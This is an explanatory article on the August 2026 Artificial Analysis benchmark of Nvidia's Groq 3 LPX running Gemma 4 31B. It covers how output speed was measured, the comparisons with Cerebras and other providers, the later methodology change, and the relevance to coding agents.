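# The Artificial Analysis speed benchmark of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, August 2026

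## What was tested, and why does generation speed matter to coding agents?

Groq 3 LPX is a rack of up to 256 processors that the chipmaker Nvidia builds solely to generate text from AI models very quickly. On 24 August 2026, at the Hot Chips conference on processor design, Nvidia announced that the rack had entered full production and published its first independent speed measurement. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ran Google's model Gemma 4 31B on the rack with 100,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one). It measured a median of 3,431 output tokens per second, according to a technical post by Nvidia.

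Nvidia (2026) rounded this to 3,400 in its press release, called it the fastest performance ever recorded for the model, and claimed four times the responsiveness of the nearest alternative. It also promised "coding in minutes versus hours". This refers to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a codebase, edits it and runs the tests with little human help. Whether faster generation would save that much time depends on how models produce text and how agents use them.

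### Nvidia, Groq and Artificial Analysis

Nvidia sells LPX as an extension of Vera Rubin NVL72, its rack of 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models). The LPX chips descend from one designed by the startup Groq, which calls it a language processing unit, or LPU. Nvidia obtained the design through a deal on Christmas Eve 2025. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) and Goldman's *After Nvidia's Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* (2026) both described the deal as a licence. Goldman put the price at $20 billion and added that most of Groq's team was also moving to Nvidia. A CNBC headline, which US senators Warren and Blumenthal cite in a letter to Nvidia about the deal, described Nvidia as "buying" Groq's assets for about the same sum.

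The licence reading is legally right. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company signed a non-exclusive licence for the LPU technology and hired certain Groq employees, but bought no customer contracts, existing products or equity. CNBC's word is still understandable given the accounts. Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion and booked most of the price, $14.4 billion, as goodwill, which is what a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. It attributes that goodwill mainly to the workforce and future development of the technology. The total was also lower than the headlines reported, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year.

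Groq announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, would join Nvidia, while the company stayed independent and kept its cloud service running. Nvidia now lists Groq among the earliest planned adopters of the rack that carries Groq's name, after the cloud company Nebius.

Artificial Analysis describes itself as an independent benchmarking company. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded it, and it is based in San Francisco. It tests models, the chips they run on, and more than 1,000 endpoints, the network addresses through which customers send requests to hosted models. The backers it names are all individuals from the technology industry, including the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, published in Ng's newsletter, disclosed his investment. Artificial Analysis does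 not name Nvidia as a backer, but does list it among the companies that cite its results.

### Why text comes out one token at a time

Inference, running a trained model to produce output, has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the input. All of the input tokens are known in advance, so the chips can process them in parallel. For each token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that later tokens will need. The system stores these in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

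In the next stage, decode, the model computes one output token, adds it to the context, which is all the text so far, and uses that context to compute the next token. Token 500 depends on token 499, so adding chips cannot let the model start on token 500 early. Speculative decoding partly gets around this limit. A small drafter model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the guesses together. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a drafter, with 0.5 billion parameters, for the model in the benchmark. But the drafter can guess wrong, and the large model still has to make repeated passes over the text.

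Each pass means fetching the model's parameters (its learned numerical weights) from memory, and with few users this fetching, more than the arithmetic, sets the pace. For the simplest case, a short context and a single chip, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the minimum time per token as

p × N / B

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one occupies, and B the bytes that the chip can read from memory per second. At 16-bit precision the weights of Gemma 4 31B fill about 64 GB, by Google DeepMind's count. Suppose a chip reads 4,000 GB per second, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. It then needs 16 milliseconds per token and cannot exceed about 62 tokens per second without speculative decoding or help from other chips. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured on LPX, a token takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

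A long context adds to the data that must be read for each new token, because the model also reads its KV cache. For Gemma 4 31B, the cache takes 1.1 GB at 32,000 tokens and 8-bit precision. Google limited the cache's growth by having five out of every six layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so tripling the context less than triples the cache.

### Why sharing a machine slows each user

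Fetching 64 GB to produce one token for one user is wasteful when the same fetch could produce a token for each of many users, so operators process requests in batches. Concurrency is the number of requests a system is serving at once. Throughput is the number of tokens per second it generates for all users together. Nvidia uses the term interactivity for the rate at which one user receives tokens.

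In the simple model in *Inference economics of language models*, the arithmetic units in small batches sit idle while they wait for memory, so adding requests fills the idle time without slowing anyone's tokens. Past a certain batch size, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads, and adding requests slows every user's tokens without lowering the cost further. Long contexts worsen the trade-off because users share the weights, but the chips must read a separate KV cache for each user.

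In one configuration that the research firm SemiAnalysis measured for its *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from roughly 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. That is about 236 users per GPU at the slow setting and fewer than one at the fast setting, where each user needs more than a whole GPU. Neither number means much without the other, because, as SemiAnalysis points out, a system can lead on throughput and still be too slow for a product that has to respond in real time. The figure of 3,431 tokens per second measures interactivity, which is the speed for each user.

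### What happens inside a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. The model receives the request and outputs a command to open two files. The agent program runs the command and appends the files' contents to the context. The model then reasons about the likely cause and writes an edit, which the program applies. The model outputs a command to run the tests, and the program appends the results, including any error messages. If the test still fails, the model uses the errors to make another attempt. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of another command.

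*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions and 357,000 steps from 43 developers using two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for their own daily work. In this paper, a step is one call to the model and the commands that follow from it (others say "turn"). A request is all the steps that serve one instruction from the user, and a session is all the requests that share a context.

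The agent removes almost nothing from the context until it nears the model's limit, then replaces the history with a summary. This happened at least once in about one session in ten. In these logs, the context grew by 1,700 to 1,850 tokens in a typical step that added to it. At that rate, an empty context reaches 100,000 tokens in fewer than 60 steps. The median step had 119,000 tokens of earlier context, 875 tokens of new input and 214 tokens of output.

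Decode is the larger part of a coding agent's work because the KV cache leaves the system little to prefill. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache. Without the cache, prefill would be the bottleneck. *CacheWise* (2026) puts the ratio of prefill to decode tokens in coding agents at about 21 times that of chatbots if nothing carries over from one turn to the next.

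The size of decode's share is less certain. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code with Gemma 4 31B, the same model as in the LPX benchmark, and with the similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B. Decode took 91.0% to 98.6% of the time spent in the model. However, they had their own two-GPU server and a cache that worked well, and they warn that running many agents at once can overflow GPU memory and force the system to recompute what it has lost. The Codex sessions in *TraceLab*, which ran on a shared commercial service, suggest a smaller share. Their median decode speed was 61.3 tokens per second, and the estimated wait before the first token of each step was 3.1 seconds. An average step produced about 416 tokens, which would take roughly 7 seconds to decode at that speed, or about two-thirds of the total wait for the model.

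At about seven seconds of decoding per step, a 300-step session involves about 34 minutes of decoding, plus about 15 minutes of waiting for first tokens, before counting the time that tests and other tools take to run. These delays add up because the steps run in sequence, since the model cannot respond to a test result before the test has run. For long sessions, this is a sound argument for fast decoding in agents.

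Most sessions are shorter than the "hundreds or thousands of inference steps" Nvidia describes. Half of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged had no more than 15 steps triggered by a tool result, one in ten had 135 or more, and only about one in a hundred passed 1,100. The average request took 4.3 minutes, so the comparison with "hours" does not fit ordinary requests. Long runs are also not always productive. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning mode switched off took up to 786 turns on a single data-analytics task. They trace these very long runs to a loop of failing edits, in which 95.4% of 2,757 attempts to change a file failed. Faster decode would have shortened the time spent in that loop but would not have fixed the edits.

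### Gemma 4 31B

Google DeepMind released the model used in the benchmark on 2 April 2026, under a licence that lets anyone download it, modify it and sell services with it. Its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 30.7 billion parameters in 60 layers and a context limit of 256,000 tokens, so the 100,000-token test filled about 40% of the window.

Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. Gemma 4 26B A4B, from the same family, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 128 small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token, plus one that always runs. Only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters are active at a time, so the chips have less to fetch. Google's *Gemma 4* launch post recommends the mixture-of-experts version for speed and the dense one for quality. Nvidia's result is on the slower design, which makes it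 more impressive, but 31 billion parameters is small. The leading open mixture-of-experts models have between several hundred billion and 1.6 trillion parameters in total, and the number active per token, often 30 to 50 billion, tends to match or exceed Gemma 4 31B's total.

Nvidia calls Gemma 4 31B an "agentic model", and Google designed it with agents in mind, but it is not a strong one by current standards. When the model was released, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) placed it three points behind the slightly smaller Qwen3.5 27B on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and attributed the gap mainly to weaker agentic performance. The index has since moved to harder tests. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* page gives the model a score of 4, against a median of 11 for open models of its size class. The model scores 43.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a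 test of coding and command-line work, but 0.0% on both the newer Terminal-Bench 4.1 and FrontierCode-AA 2.0, another coding test.

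## What did Artificial Analysis measure, and how?

The August test measured the speed of Gemma 4 31B's answers, not their quality. Artificial Analysis regularly runs such tests on commercial endpoints. According to Nvidia, the company used the same suite on LPX, with prompts of 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published its own account of the test. Nvidia released the results, and most details of the test conditions come from trade publications that covered the launch. The test was third-party only in that Artificial Analysis sent the requests and timed the responses, using a machine that Nvidia supplied and configured.

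That is still better evidence than a manufacturer's own figure. At Hot Chips, Igor Arsovski, Nvidia's vice-president of hardware and formerly Groq's chief architect, showed a demonstration of the same model running at 10,996 tokens per second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that Arsovski labelled this figure "self-reported" and told the audience that the aim was independent benchmarks they could trust. The demonstration was more than three times as fast as the independent measurement, so the two figures should not be confused. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) rounds the demonstration figure to 11,000 and presents it without qualification as the speed at which a rack can decode.

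### Fifty requests, one at a time

Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark on 21 August, three days before the announcement, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production*. It tested a private, pre-release endpoint that customers could not yet use. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another and took the median.

Each request began with a prompt of about 100,000 tokens, consisting of long-form text and a task. The LPX system processed the prompt and streamed its answer, and Artificial Analysis' program timed the text as it arrived. The program sent the next prompt only when the answer was complete, so concurrency never rose above one. This gave 50 speeds, with a median of 3,431 tokens per second. A median suits this kind of data because one stalled connection would affect it much less than it could affect an average.

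The choice of prompts affects the measured speed. In version 2.2.0 of its methodology, which took effect on 2 March 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its prompts with a more varied set covering more types of task. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* gives speculative decoding as the reason. A drafter guesses predictable text, such as boilerplate code, correctly more often than unpredictable text, so a system that uses one runs faster on some answers than on others. A narrow set of prompts could make such a system look faster or slower than it usually is.

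Sending one request at a time was also a standard option under version 2.2.0, alongside a test with parallel prompts. On a public endpoint, though, the tester's request shares the hardware with other customers' traffic, while on a private one it may have the hardware to itself. Tom's Hardware points out that serving a single request produces the highest speed per user that the hardware can reach. The LPX figure is much closer to a maximum of this kind, whereas *Benchmarking Methodology* says that Artificial Analysis's performance results represent what customers experience in practice, not the most a hardware platform can do.

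The sample also covered little running time. Nvidia did not publish the length of the answers, but if each had 1,000 tokens, decoding all 50 would take about 15 seconds. That is probably enough to measure the speed of an otherwise idle machine, but it cannot show how the speed holds up over a day of customer traffic. Artificial Analysis' routine measurements are meant to show that. At the time, Artificial Analysis tested public endpoints every three hours and based its headline speeds on the previous 72 hours. Nvidia also gave no range or percentiles for the 50 requests, although it gave an 80th percentile for a coding test that it ran itself.

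### The two results

The median speed was 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000 input tokens and 3,382 with 10,000. Nvidia describes the shorter test as a check on whether LPX would perform similarly at that length, and it did. Generation was 1.4% faster with the longer context, which is unexpected because a longer context gives the chips more data to read for each token. Differences between the prompts or ordinary variation between runs could explain a gap that small.

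At the time, Artificial Analysis' website showed results for 10,000 input tokens by default. Nvidia led with the 100,000-token result instead. That length is more relevant to coding agents, since the median step that Zhu and colleagues logged had slightly more than 100,000 tokens of context.

Nvidia's technical post and Tom's Hardware both give 3,431 tokens per second at 100,000 tokens of context, but a chart caption in StorageReview's article gives 3,401, and the article's text rounds the figure to 3,400. StorageReview does not explain the 3,401, which could be a misprint or come from a slightly different calculation. 3,431 is the better figure to use because two sources give it, though the difference is under 1% and both figures are about four times the next-fastest result.

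The accounts also differ on where the machine was. Nvidia says it set up the LPX system in its own data centres, whereas Tom's Hardware describes the endpoint as "served through Google Cloud". The most likely explanation is that Tom's Hardware confused the source of the requests with the machine answering them. Artificial Analysis runs its testing program on Google Cloud, in the us-central1 region, so the requests would have come from Google's cloud even if Nvidia's machine was answering them. Nvidia's account also fits better with its press release, which does not name Google among the product's first adopters. The requests may still have passed through a Google service on their way to Nvidia's hardware.

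The location has little effect on the measured speed. A constant network delay postpones the first and last tokens by the same amount, and the August measure depended only on the time between them. An uneven delay can change the result noticeably when answers arrive this fast. A 1,000-token answer at 3,431 tokens per second takes 0.29 seconds, so if the network delayed the last token by an extra 0.03 seconds, the measured speed would fall by about 9%. Taking the median of 50 requests protects against occasional uneven delays, but not against one that affects most of the requests.

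### Whether the output was as good

A provider can make a model faster by storing its weights less precisely, a technique called quantization. Halving the number of bits in each weight can nearly double the speed when memory is the limit, but it can also make the model's answers worse. A speed record is therefore worth less without some assurance about the precision of the weights. At least one public provider of Gemma 4 31B, the software company Modular, offers a version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format.

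Nvidia says that testing by Artificial Analysis and by Nvidia itself confirmed that the configuration used for both results involved no loss of precision or model quality. It does not say which tests were run, what the model scored, or what it was compared against. "No loss of precision" most naturally means that the system ran the weights at the 16 bits in which Google released them. This is possible because the 64 GB of weights fit in the 128 GB of memory in a full LPX rack. But a company might also use the phrase for an 8-bit version whose test scores had not dropped.

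Artificial Analysis could check the claim with its Endpoint Accuracy Index, which it runs on selected open models to find out whether quantization and other serving choices affect quality. It also requires the providers it lists to confirm, if asked, the precision and context length they serve. Publishing LPX's score on such a test alongside the score of an unmodified copy of Gemma 4 31B would settle the question. Without those scores, outsiders cannot check the claim, though it is plausible and Artificial Analysis' reported involvement gives it some weight.

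### What "output speed" meant in August

Artificial Analysis' *LLM Performance Leaderboard* defined output speed as the tokens received per second while the model is generating them, after the first chunk of the response has arrived. In other words:

output speed = output tokens / (time of last token − time of first token)

Time to first token, a separate measure, includes network delay, any time the request spends in a queue, and prefill, which in this test meant processing 100,000 tokens. None of these delays affected the 3,431 figure.

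Including the time taken to read the prompt would have obscured how fast the chip decodes, so measuring decoding speed separately was appropriate for a chip built for decode. But this measurement does not by itself support Nvidia's claim of four times the responsiveness, since how responsive a system feels to a user surely depends partly on the wait for it to start.

Each model's tokenizer divides text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 110 for another. To compare models fairly, Artificial Analysis recounted all output with a single tokenizer, OpenAI's o200k_base. The reported speed can therefore differ from the rate at which a model generated its own tokens. If Gemma's tokenizer hypothetically divided the same text into 5% more tokens, LPX would have been generating about 3,600 of them per second. The recount doesn't affect comparisons between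 systems running the same model, because it changes all their speeds by about the same proportion.

### The new method since November

On 3 November 2026, ten weeks after the LPX announcement, Artificial Analysis introduced version 3.0.0 of its methodology, which changed almost every part of this procedure.

| | Version 2.2.0 (March 2026) | Version 3.0.0 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of output speed | From the first token to the last | From sending the request to the last token |
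| Load | Single and parallel prompts, as separate tests | Every workload under the same sustained concurrent load |
| Token count | o200k_base tokenizer for all models | Count reported by each provider |
| Workloads | 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 input tokens, plus images | The same three lengths, plus multi-turn agentic tasks |
| Headline speed | Median for 10,000 input tokens over 72 hours | Average of all workloads over five days |

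The agentic tasks come from Artificial Analysis' coding, knowledge-work and automation evaluations. Artificial Analysis calculates the speed of a session by dividing its output tokens by the total time the endpoint took to answer, excluding the time tools took to run. It also records how much of the input came from the provider's cache. Coding agents depend heavily on how well a system reuses its cache between turns, which a single request with a fresh 100,000-token prompt cannot show.

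Artificial Analysis now also records a speed of zero for any request that fails because of an error or timeout on the provider's side. A provider can no longer keep a high measured speed by answering some requests very quickly and dropping others.

The new method is better suited to testing Nvidia's claims about agents than the one that produced Nvidia's result. Artificial Analysis now tests under load because this better represents how endpoints perform in production, and it has dropped the single-prompt test used for LPX. The new token count relies on the providers' own reports, which is a drawback, but it matches what customers pay for.

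Comparing the old and new figures would exaggerate LPX's lead, possibly by a lot. The competitors' speeds on Artificial Analysis' website today include the initial wait and were measured under load, whereas LPX's 3,431 excludes that wait and comes from a single user.

### How much the first wait matters

The effect of the new timing is easy to calculate. If N is the number of output tokens, W the wait for the first one in seconds, and v the speed under the old definition, the new speed is

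N / (W + N / v)

Suppose, for illustration, that the wait for a 1,000-token answer is 2 seconds on every system. At 3,431 tokens per second, decoding takes 0.29 seconds and the whole response takes 2.29 seconds, so the new speed is about 436 tokens per second. The next-fastest public endpoint in Nvidia's comparison reached 870 tokens per second, so decoding takes 1.15 seconds and the new speed is about 318. The change in how speed is calculated reduces the lead from 3.9 times to 1.4 times.

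The lead returns when answers are longer. In the table, the assumed wait stays at 2 seconds and the length of the answer varies. The shortest length, 214 tokens, is the median output of a step in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, and the 5,000-token length comes from Nvidia's own example of agentic coding.

| Output tokens | New speed if the old was 3,431 | New speed if the old was 870 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
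| 214 | 104 | 95 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 436 | 318 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 1,446 | 645 | 2.2 |
| 20,000 | 2,555 | 800 | 3.2 |

With a 2-second wait, even a chip that decoded instantly could not exceed 500 tokens per second on a 1,000-token answer. LPX's 436 is already close to that limit, so for answers of this length, shortening the wait would help the user far more than speeding up decoding.

These comparisons assume that both systems take equally long to start answering, which may not be true. If LPX started after half a second and its competitor after 2 seconds, LPX would finish a 1,000-token answer about 4.0 times as fast, slightly more than the original figure. Faster decoding saves LPX only 0.86 seconds on an answer of that length, so if it started 0.86 seconds later than its competitor, the two would finish at the same time.

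Nvidia did not publish a time to first token for the August test in its technical post or press release, and the reports by StorageReview and ServeTheHome do not give one either. Nvidia also does not say which chips processed the prompts. It designed LPX to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which can take over this step, called prefill, and the time to first token would depend on whether they did so in this test.

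Figures for other systems give a rough idea of the normal wait. For Gemma 4 31B with its reasoning mode off, Artificial Analysis lists 0.39, 0.72 and 0.86 seconds as the shortest waits among public endpoints. Those are headline figures and not specific to prompts of 100,000 tokens, which generally take longer. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how the wait grows with context length in two families of commercial models. For Anthropic's Claude models, it rose roughly in proportion to the added tokens, while for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, each further block of tokens added more delay than the one before. A good cache shortens the wait in agentic work but does not remove it. The Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged still had an estimated wait of 3.1 seconds per step. An assumption of 2 seconds is therefore reasonable for a commercial service, but these figures don't show how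 long the wait is on LPX.

In one real case, the initial wait cancelled out a lead in speed. On Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning)* page, under the older method, the chipmaker SambaNova's endpoint generated 488 tokens per second and Modular's generated 290. Yet Modular's began its answer first, after 6.41 seconds against SambaNova's 6.82. These times include the reasoning that the model does before it answers, which SambaNova's endpoint should have finished sooner, so its initial wait must have been long enough to use up that advantage.

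## Which systems was Groq 3 LPX compared with, and where did it rank?

LPX came first by a wide margin. Nvidia's chart compared it with public providers of Gemma 4 31B at 100,000 input tokens, and Tom's Hardware reports that the next-fastest ran at 870 tokens per second. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Register, gives 882 and identifies the provider as Cerebras. Cerebras is a chipmaker that builds each processor from an entire silicon wafer and, like Groq, relies on very fast on-chip memory.

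Nvidia did not name the runner-up. ServeTheHome wrote that it "looks to be" a CS-3, the Cerebras machine built around that processor. This identification is fairly safe, because no provider except Cerebras exceeds 550 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' public figures for this model, even with prompts a tenth as long.

The small gap between 870 and 882 probably arose because speeds for public endpoints came from a moving 72-hour window, so an endpoint's figure would change slightly from day to day.

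### The rest of the field

Press coverage of the chart gives no speeds below second place. For prompts of 10,000 tokens, however, Artificial Analysis listed eleven public providers of the model in about late September 2026, led by SambaNova at 488 tokens per second. The table combines those figures with the published results for LPX and Cerebras, all in output tokens per second under the older method.

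| System | 10,000 input tokens | 100,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX (private endpoint) | 3,382 | 3,431 |
| Cerebras | 1,851 (June, input length presumed) | 870 or 882 |
| SambaNova | 488 | not reported |
| Modular (4-bit weights) | 296 | not reported |
| FriendliAI | 139 | not reported |
| Parasail | 81 | not reported |
| CoreWeave | 64 | not reported |
| Six others | 8 to 55 | not reported |

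The speeds of the six others come from a more detailed table on the same page, which differs slightly from the page's summary. For example, the table lists SambaNova at 543 tokens per second and Modular at 263. The median of the table's eleven providers is 54 tokens per second, so LPX was about 63 times as fast as a typical public endpoint for this model.

Artificial Analysis lists providers but not the chips they use. SambaNova makes its own chips. Most of the others probably run GPUs, because the median speed on the list is almost exactly that of a typical GPU endpoint, about 53 tokens per second. That figure follows from Cerebras's description of 1,851 tokens per second as 35 times the speed of a typical GPU endpoint.

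Cerebras is missing from the list. Cerebras (2026) opened its Gemma 4 31B endpoint on 29 June 2026 and described it as a "public preview for a limited time". Sim, a third-party catalogue of models, gives a context limit of 131,000 tokens and a price of $0.99 per million input tokens and $1.49 per million output tokens. This context limit is about half of what the model supports, but a 100,000-token prompt fits.

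The preview may have ended between August and late September, or Artificial Analysis may have stopped listing it. Artificial Analysis' undated *Cerebras* page lists only one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at two reasoning settings. Anyone who checked Nvidia's claim against the public list in the autumn would therefore have seen SambaNova as the nearest competitor, with Nvidia leading by 6.9 times on the 10,000-token workload. That would overstate the lead over the best competing hardware, since Cerebras had already shown much higher speeds.

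### Where "4x" comes from

Dividing 3,431 by 870 gives 3.94, and dividing it by 882 gives 3.89, so rounding either to four is reasonable. Nvidia promised "4x faster responsiveness" in its press release, and in a blog post the same day it called LPX four times faster than the nearest alternative platform. Groq wrote of "4x higher interactivity" in its announcement. Groq's wording is the most accurate because Artificial Analysis timed interactivity.

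Cerebras reported that its endpoint returned the first token of an answer after 1.5 seconds, including the time the model spent reasoning. Nvidia has not published a figure for this wait, which is what responsiveness ordinarily means. In the late-September list, the shortest such wait was Modular's, at 6.29 seconds. LPX may well beat 1.5 seconds, since it would get through the reasoning faster, but that depends on how long it takes to process the prompt.

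The ratio of four also depends heavily on prompt length. Cerebras attributes its figure of 1,851 tokens per second to Artificial Analysis but does not give the input length. The default at the time was 10,000 tokens, so the figure was most likely measured at that length. If so, LPX was about 1.8 times as fast at 10,000 tokens (3,382 / 1,851). In a developer guide dated 8 July, Cerebras (2026) gave its endpoint's speed as about 2,300 tokens per second, which would reduce the ratio to about 1.5. Nvidia therefore had a much larger lead on the longer prompts it chose to headline.

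It is unclear why Cerebras slowed by more than half. The larger KV cache does not seem to account for it. Scaling up Google's figure gives a cache of less than 3.5 GB for 100,000 tokens at 8-bit precision, compared with about 31 GB of weights, so reading it would add only about a tenth to the data fetched per token. The CS-3 may handle long contexts inefficiently for some other reason. Or the endpoint may have been busier in August than in its first days in June, in which case heavier traffic would explain part of Nvidia's fourfold lead.

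### One tester against paying customers

The providers in Nvidia's comparison ran serverless endpoints, where customers pay by the token and share the machines. The tester was the only user on LPX. Tom's Hardware concluded that the LPX figure was "not directly comparable" with the others.

The difference matters because changing the number of users served at once is the main way to change the speed per user on given hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*. In the SemiAnalysis benchmark described earlier, varying this number changed the speed per user by a factor of ten, while LPX's lead over Cerebras was a factor of four.

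Sharing alone is unlikely to explain the whole result. SemiAnalysis's factor of ten came from GPUs running a different workload, and it is far smaller than the 63-fold gap between LPX and the median public endpoint. Most of those providers would not have come near 3,000 tokens per second even with no other customers on their machines. SemiAnalysis says the other way to raise speed is to change the hardware, and gives Cerebras and Groq as examples. The LPX result is therefore strong evidence of a real hardware advantage over GPU services.

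The evidence is weaker for the comparison with Cerebras. A CS-3 serving a single user would probably have been faster than 870 tokens per second, and the June and July figures suggest it could have been at least twice as fast. How much faster depends on how many customers were using the endpoint during the August measurements, and Cerebras has not published that number. A fair test would run both machines with one user or under the same load.

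There is still a good case for publishing the comparison. No customer could buy access to LPX in August, so outsiders could measure it only through a private endpoint. Single-user speed is also worth knowing for a machine designed for very fast generation, even if shared use rarely permits it. Nothing published suggests that Cerebras could have closed the gap completely. Its own figure of 2,300 tokens per second is well below LPX's independent result and further below the 10,996 that Nvidia demonstrated at Hot Chips, although the two companies may have used different prompts and settings. The claim that LPX was the fastest system yet recorded on Gemma 4 31B is therefore better supported than the claim that it was four times as fast as the nearest alternative platform.

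### What Artificial Analysis requires of public listings

A cloud provider that served Artificial Analysis this way on a public endpoint would have broken the integrity terms that Artificial Analysis publishes for every provider whose serverless endpoints it lists. The terms require the provider to serve test requests on the same configuration an ordinary developer would get. A provider may not identify the tester's traffic and treat it differently, send it to separate hardware or a priority queue that is not generally available, or substitute a different version of the model or a different precision. It also may not run test requests in smaller batches than it uses for everyone else, which the terms give as an example of a way to speed up each request.

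Artificial Analysis checks for this by sending identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts that look like ordinary developers' accounts. If the results differ materially, it investigates. It can then withhold the measurements, repeat them from an ordinary account, remove the provider from its leaderboards or announce publicly that the performance the provider delivered was unrepresentative.

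All of these rules compare the tester's treatment with that of ordinary customers, and LPX had no ordinary customers in August. Nvidia was not presenting the machine as a service already on sale, and Artificial Analysis knew that it was testing a private endpoint. The terms are meant to stop a provider from secretly giving the tester something better than it sells, so they don't cover a test that everyone knows is private. Their assurance about listed speeds doesn't cover such a test either.

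Nvidia's technical post stated that the company had set up the system in its own data centres, but its press release, which carried the fourfold claim to a much wider audience, mentioned neither the private endpoint used for Groq 3 LPX nor the shared endpoints it was compared with. Readers learned of the difference from trade publications such as StorageReview, which advised that the comparison was "worth reading carefully" because the competing figures came from live production services.

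The terms would allow a provider to list an unusually fast LPX service, because they permit performance features that any customer can obtain on equivalent terms, including published service tiers. If Nebius or Groq sold a premium tier with very few users per machine, and Artificial Analysis bought it like any other customer, the resulting speed would be a legitimate public result. The obstacle is that the provider would have to charge a high price for such a tier.

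### Replies from rivals

Cerebras has responded to an Nvidia speed record before by announcing a faster result. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at 1,038 tokens per second on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. Within a week, Cerebras announced that Artificial Analysis had measured its endpoint at 2,522, about 2.4 times as fast. The announcement quoted Artificial Analysis' co-founder Micah Hill-Smith confirming that Cerebras had beaten the record. The same comparison included results of 794 for SambaNova and 549 for Groq, which then still sold access to an earlier generation of its chips. Groq's service ran at about a fifth of Cerebras' speed, so LPX's first place on Gemma 4 31B is a large change for Groq's technology, even allowing for the different model and the private endpoint.

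Neither Cerebras nor any other competitor seems to have made a comparable reply to the August result. No one appears to have published a faster independent measurement of Gemma 4 31B since.

On 1 December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia instead announced a multiyear partnership. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, the generation before Vera Rubin, process the prompts, and Cerebras CS-3 systems generate the output. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), Cerebras expects to offer the combined system through its own cloud before the end of the year and has begun installing it in customers' data centres. A roadmap for 2027 extends the design to Vera Rubin NVL72 and two future Cerebras machines.

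Nvidia is thus supplying the prefill half of a system whose decode half does the same job as LPX. This suggests that Nvidia does not see LPX as the only worthwhile way to generate tokens quickly, though it sells GPUs either way. The companies gave no speed for the combined system. Moving prefill onto GPUs should let the CS-3 systems run only decode, which could make a busy shared endpoint faster. The August ranking may therefore be out of date already or soon, but there is no measurement yet to confirm this.

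### Public availability

"Full production" in Nvidia's announcement referred to manufacturing the racks, not to whether developers could use them. Nebius, the first cloud company to adopt LPX, planned to add it to Token Factory, its service for running models, but Nvidia's press release gave no date. Customers would reach it through the programming interface they already use.

Groq's announcement was no more specific. The company had become an official Nvidia cloud partner in August and was working with the computer maker Dell to install LPX alongside Vera Rubin NVL72. A Dell executive quoted in the announcement spoke of infrastructure "that customers can use today", but Groq's own text refers to "when" it brings LPX capacity online. Groq was better placed to know the state of its own service, so its suggestion that LPX was not yet online is more believable. The Dell executive may have meant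 equipment that cloud companies could order.

By November neither company had a listed endpoint for Gemma 4 31B, the model in the benchmark. A version of the Artificial Analysis provider page that uses the new method lists ten providers of the model, and Nebius, Groq and Cerebras are not among them. Either cloud company could be running other models on LPX, or offering LPX to selected customers, without appearing there. The public list still had no figure for Gemma 4 31B on LPX to compare with the private one.

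If an LPX endpoint joins the list, its measured speed will almost certainly be well below 3,431, even if the hardware performs as it did in August. The new method and the load from the provider's other customers will both lower it.

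## Was agentic coding itself measured?

No published test has run a coding agent on Groq 3 LPX. Nvidia's press release linked LPX with "agentic coding and other latency-sensitive workloads", but Artificial Analysis timed single long requests without tools or a second turn, and did not score finished coding tasks.

In June, writing about a different benchmark, Nvidia objected that existing tests measured one call to a model and "weren't designed for agentic workloads", in which calls form long chains, the context keeps growing and tools add delays. The same objection applies to the result Nvidia led with in August.

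### What one long request can show

The August result is still relevant to coding agents, because each step of an agent's work, like each request in the test, starts from a long context and ends with the model generating tokens. If a machine decoded more slowly as the context grew, the agent would slow down as its session went on. LPX ran at about the same speed with 10,000 tokens of input as with 100,000, so decoding should stay fast through most of an ordinary session. Nvidia forecasts that the speed will hold for several hundred thousand tokens, but Gemma 4 31B cannot take more than 256,000.

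The lack of a coding score matters less than it may seem, because Gemma 4 31B should write equally good code on any hardware that runs it accurately.

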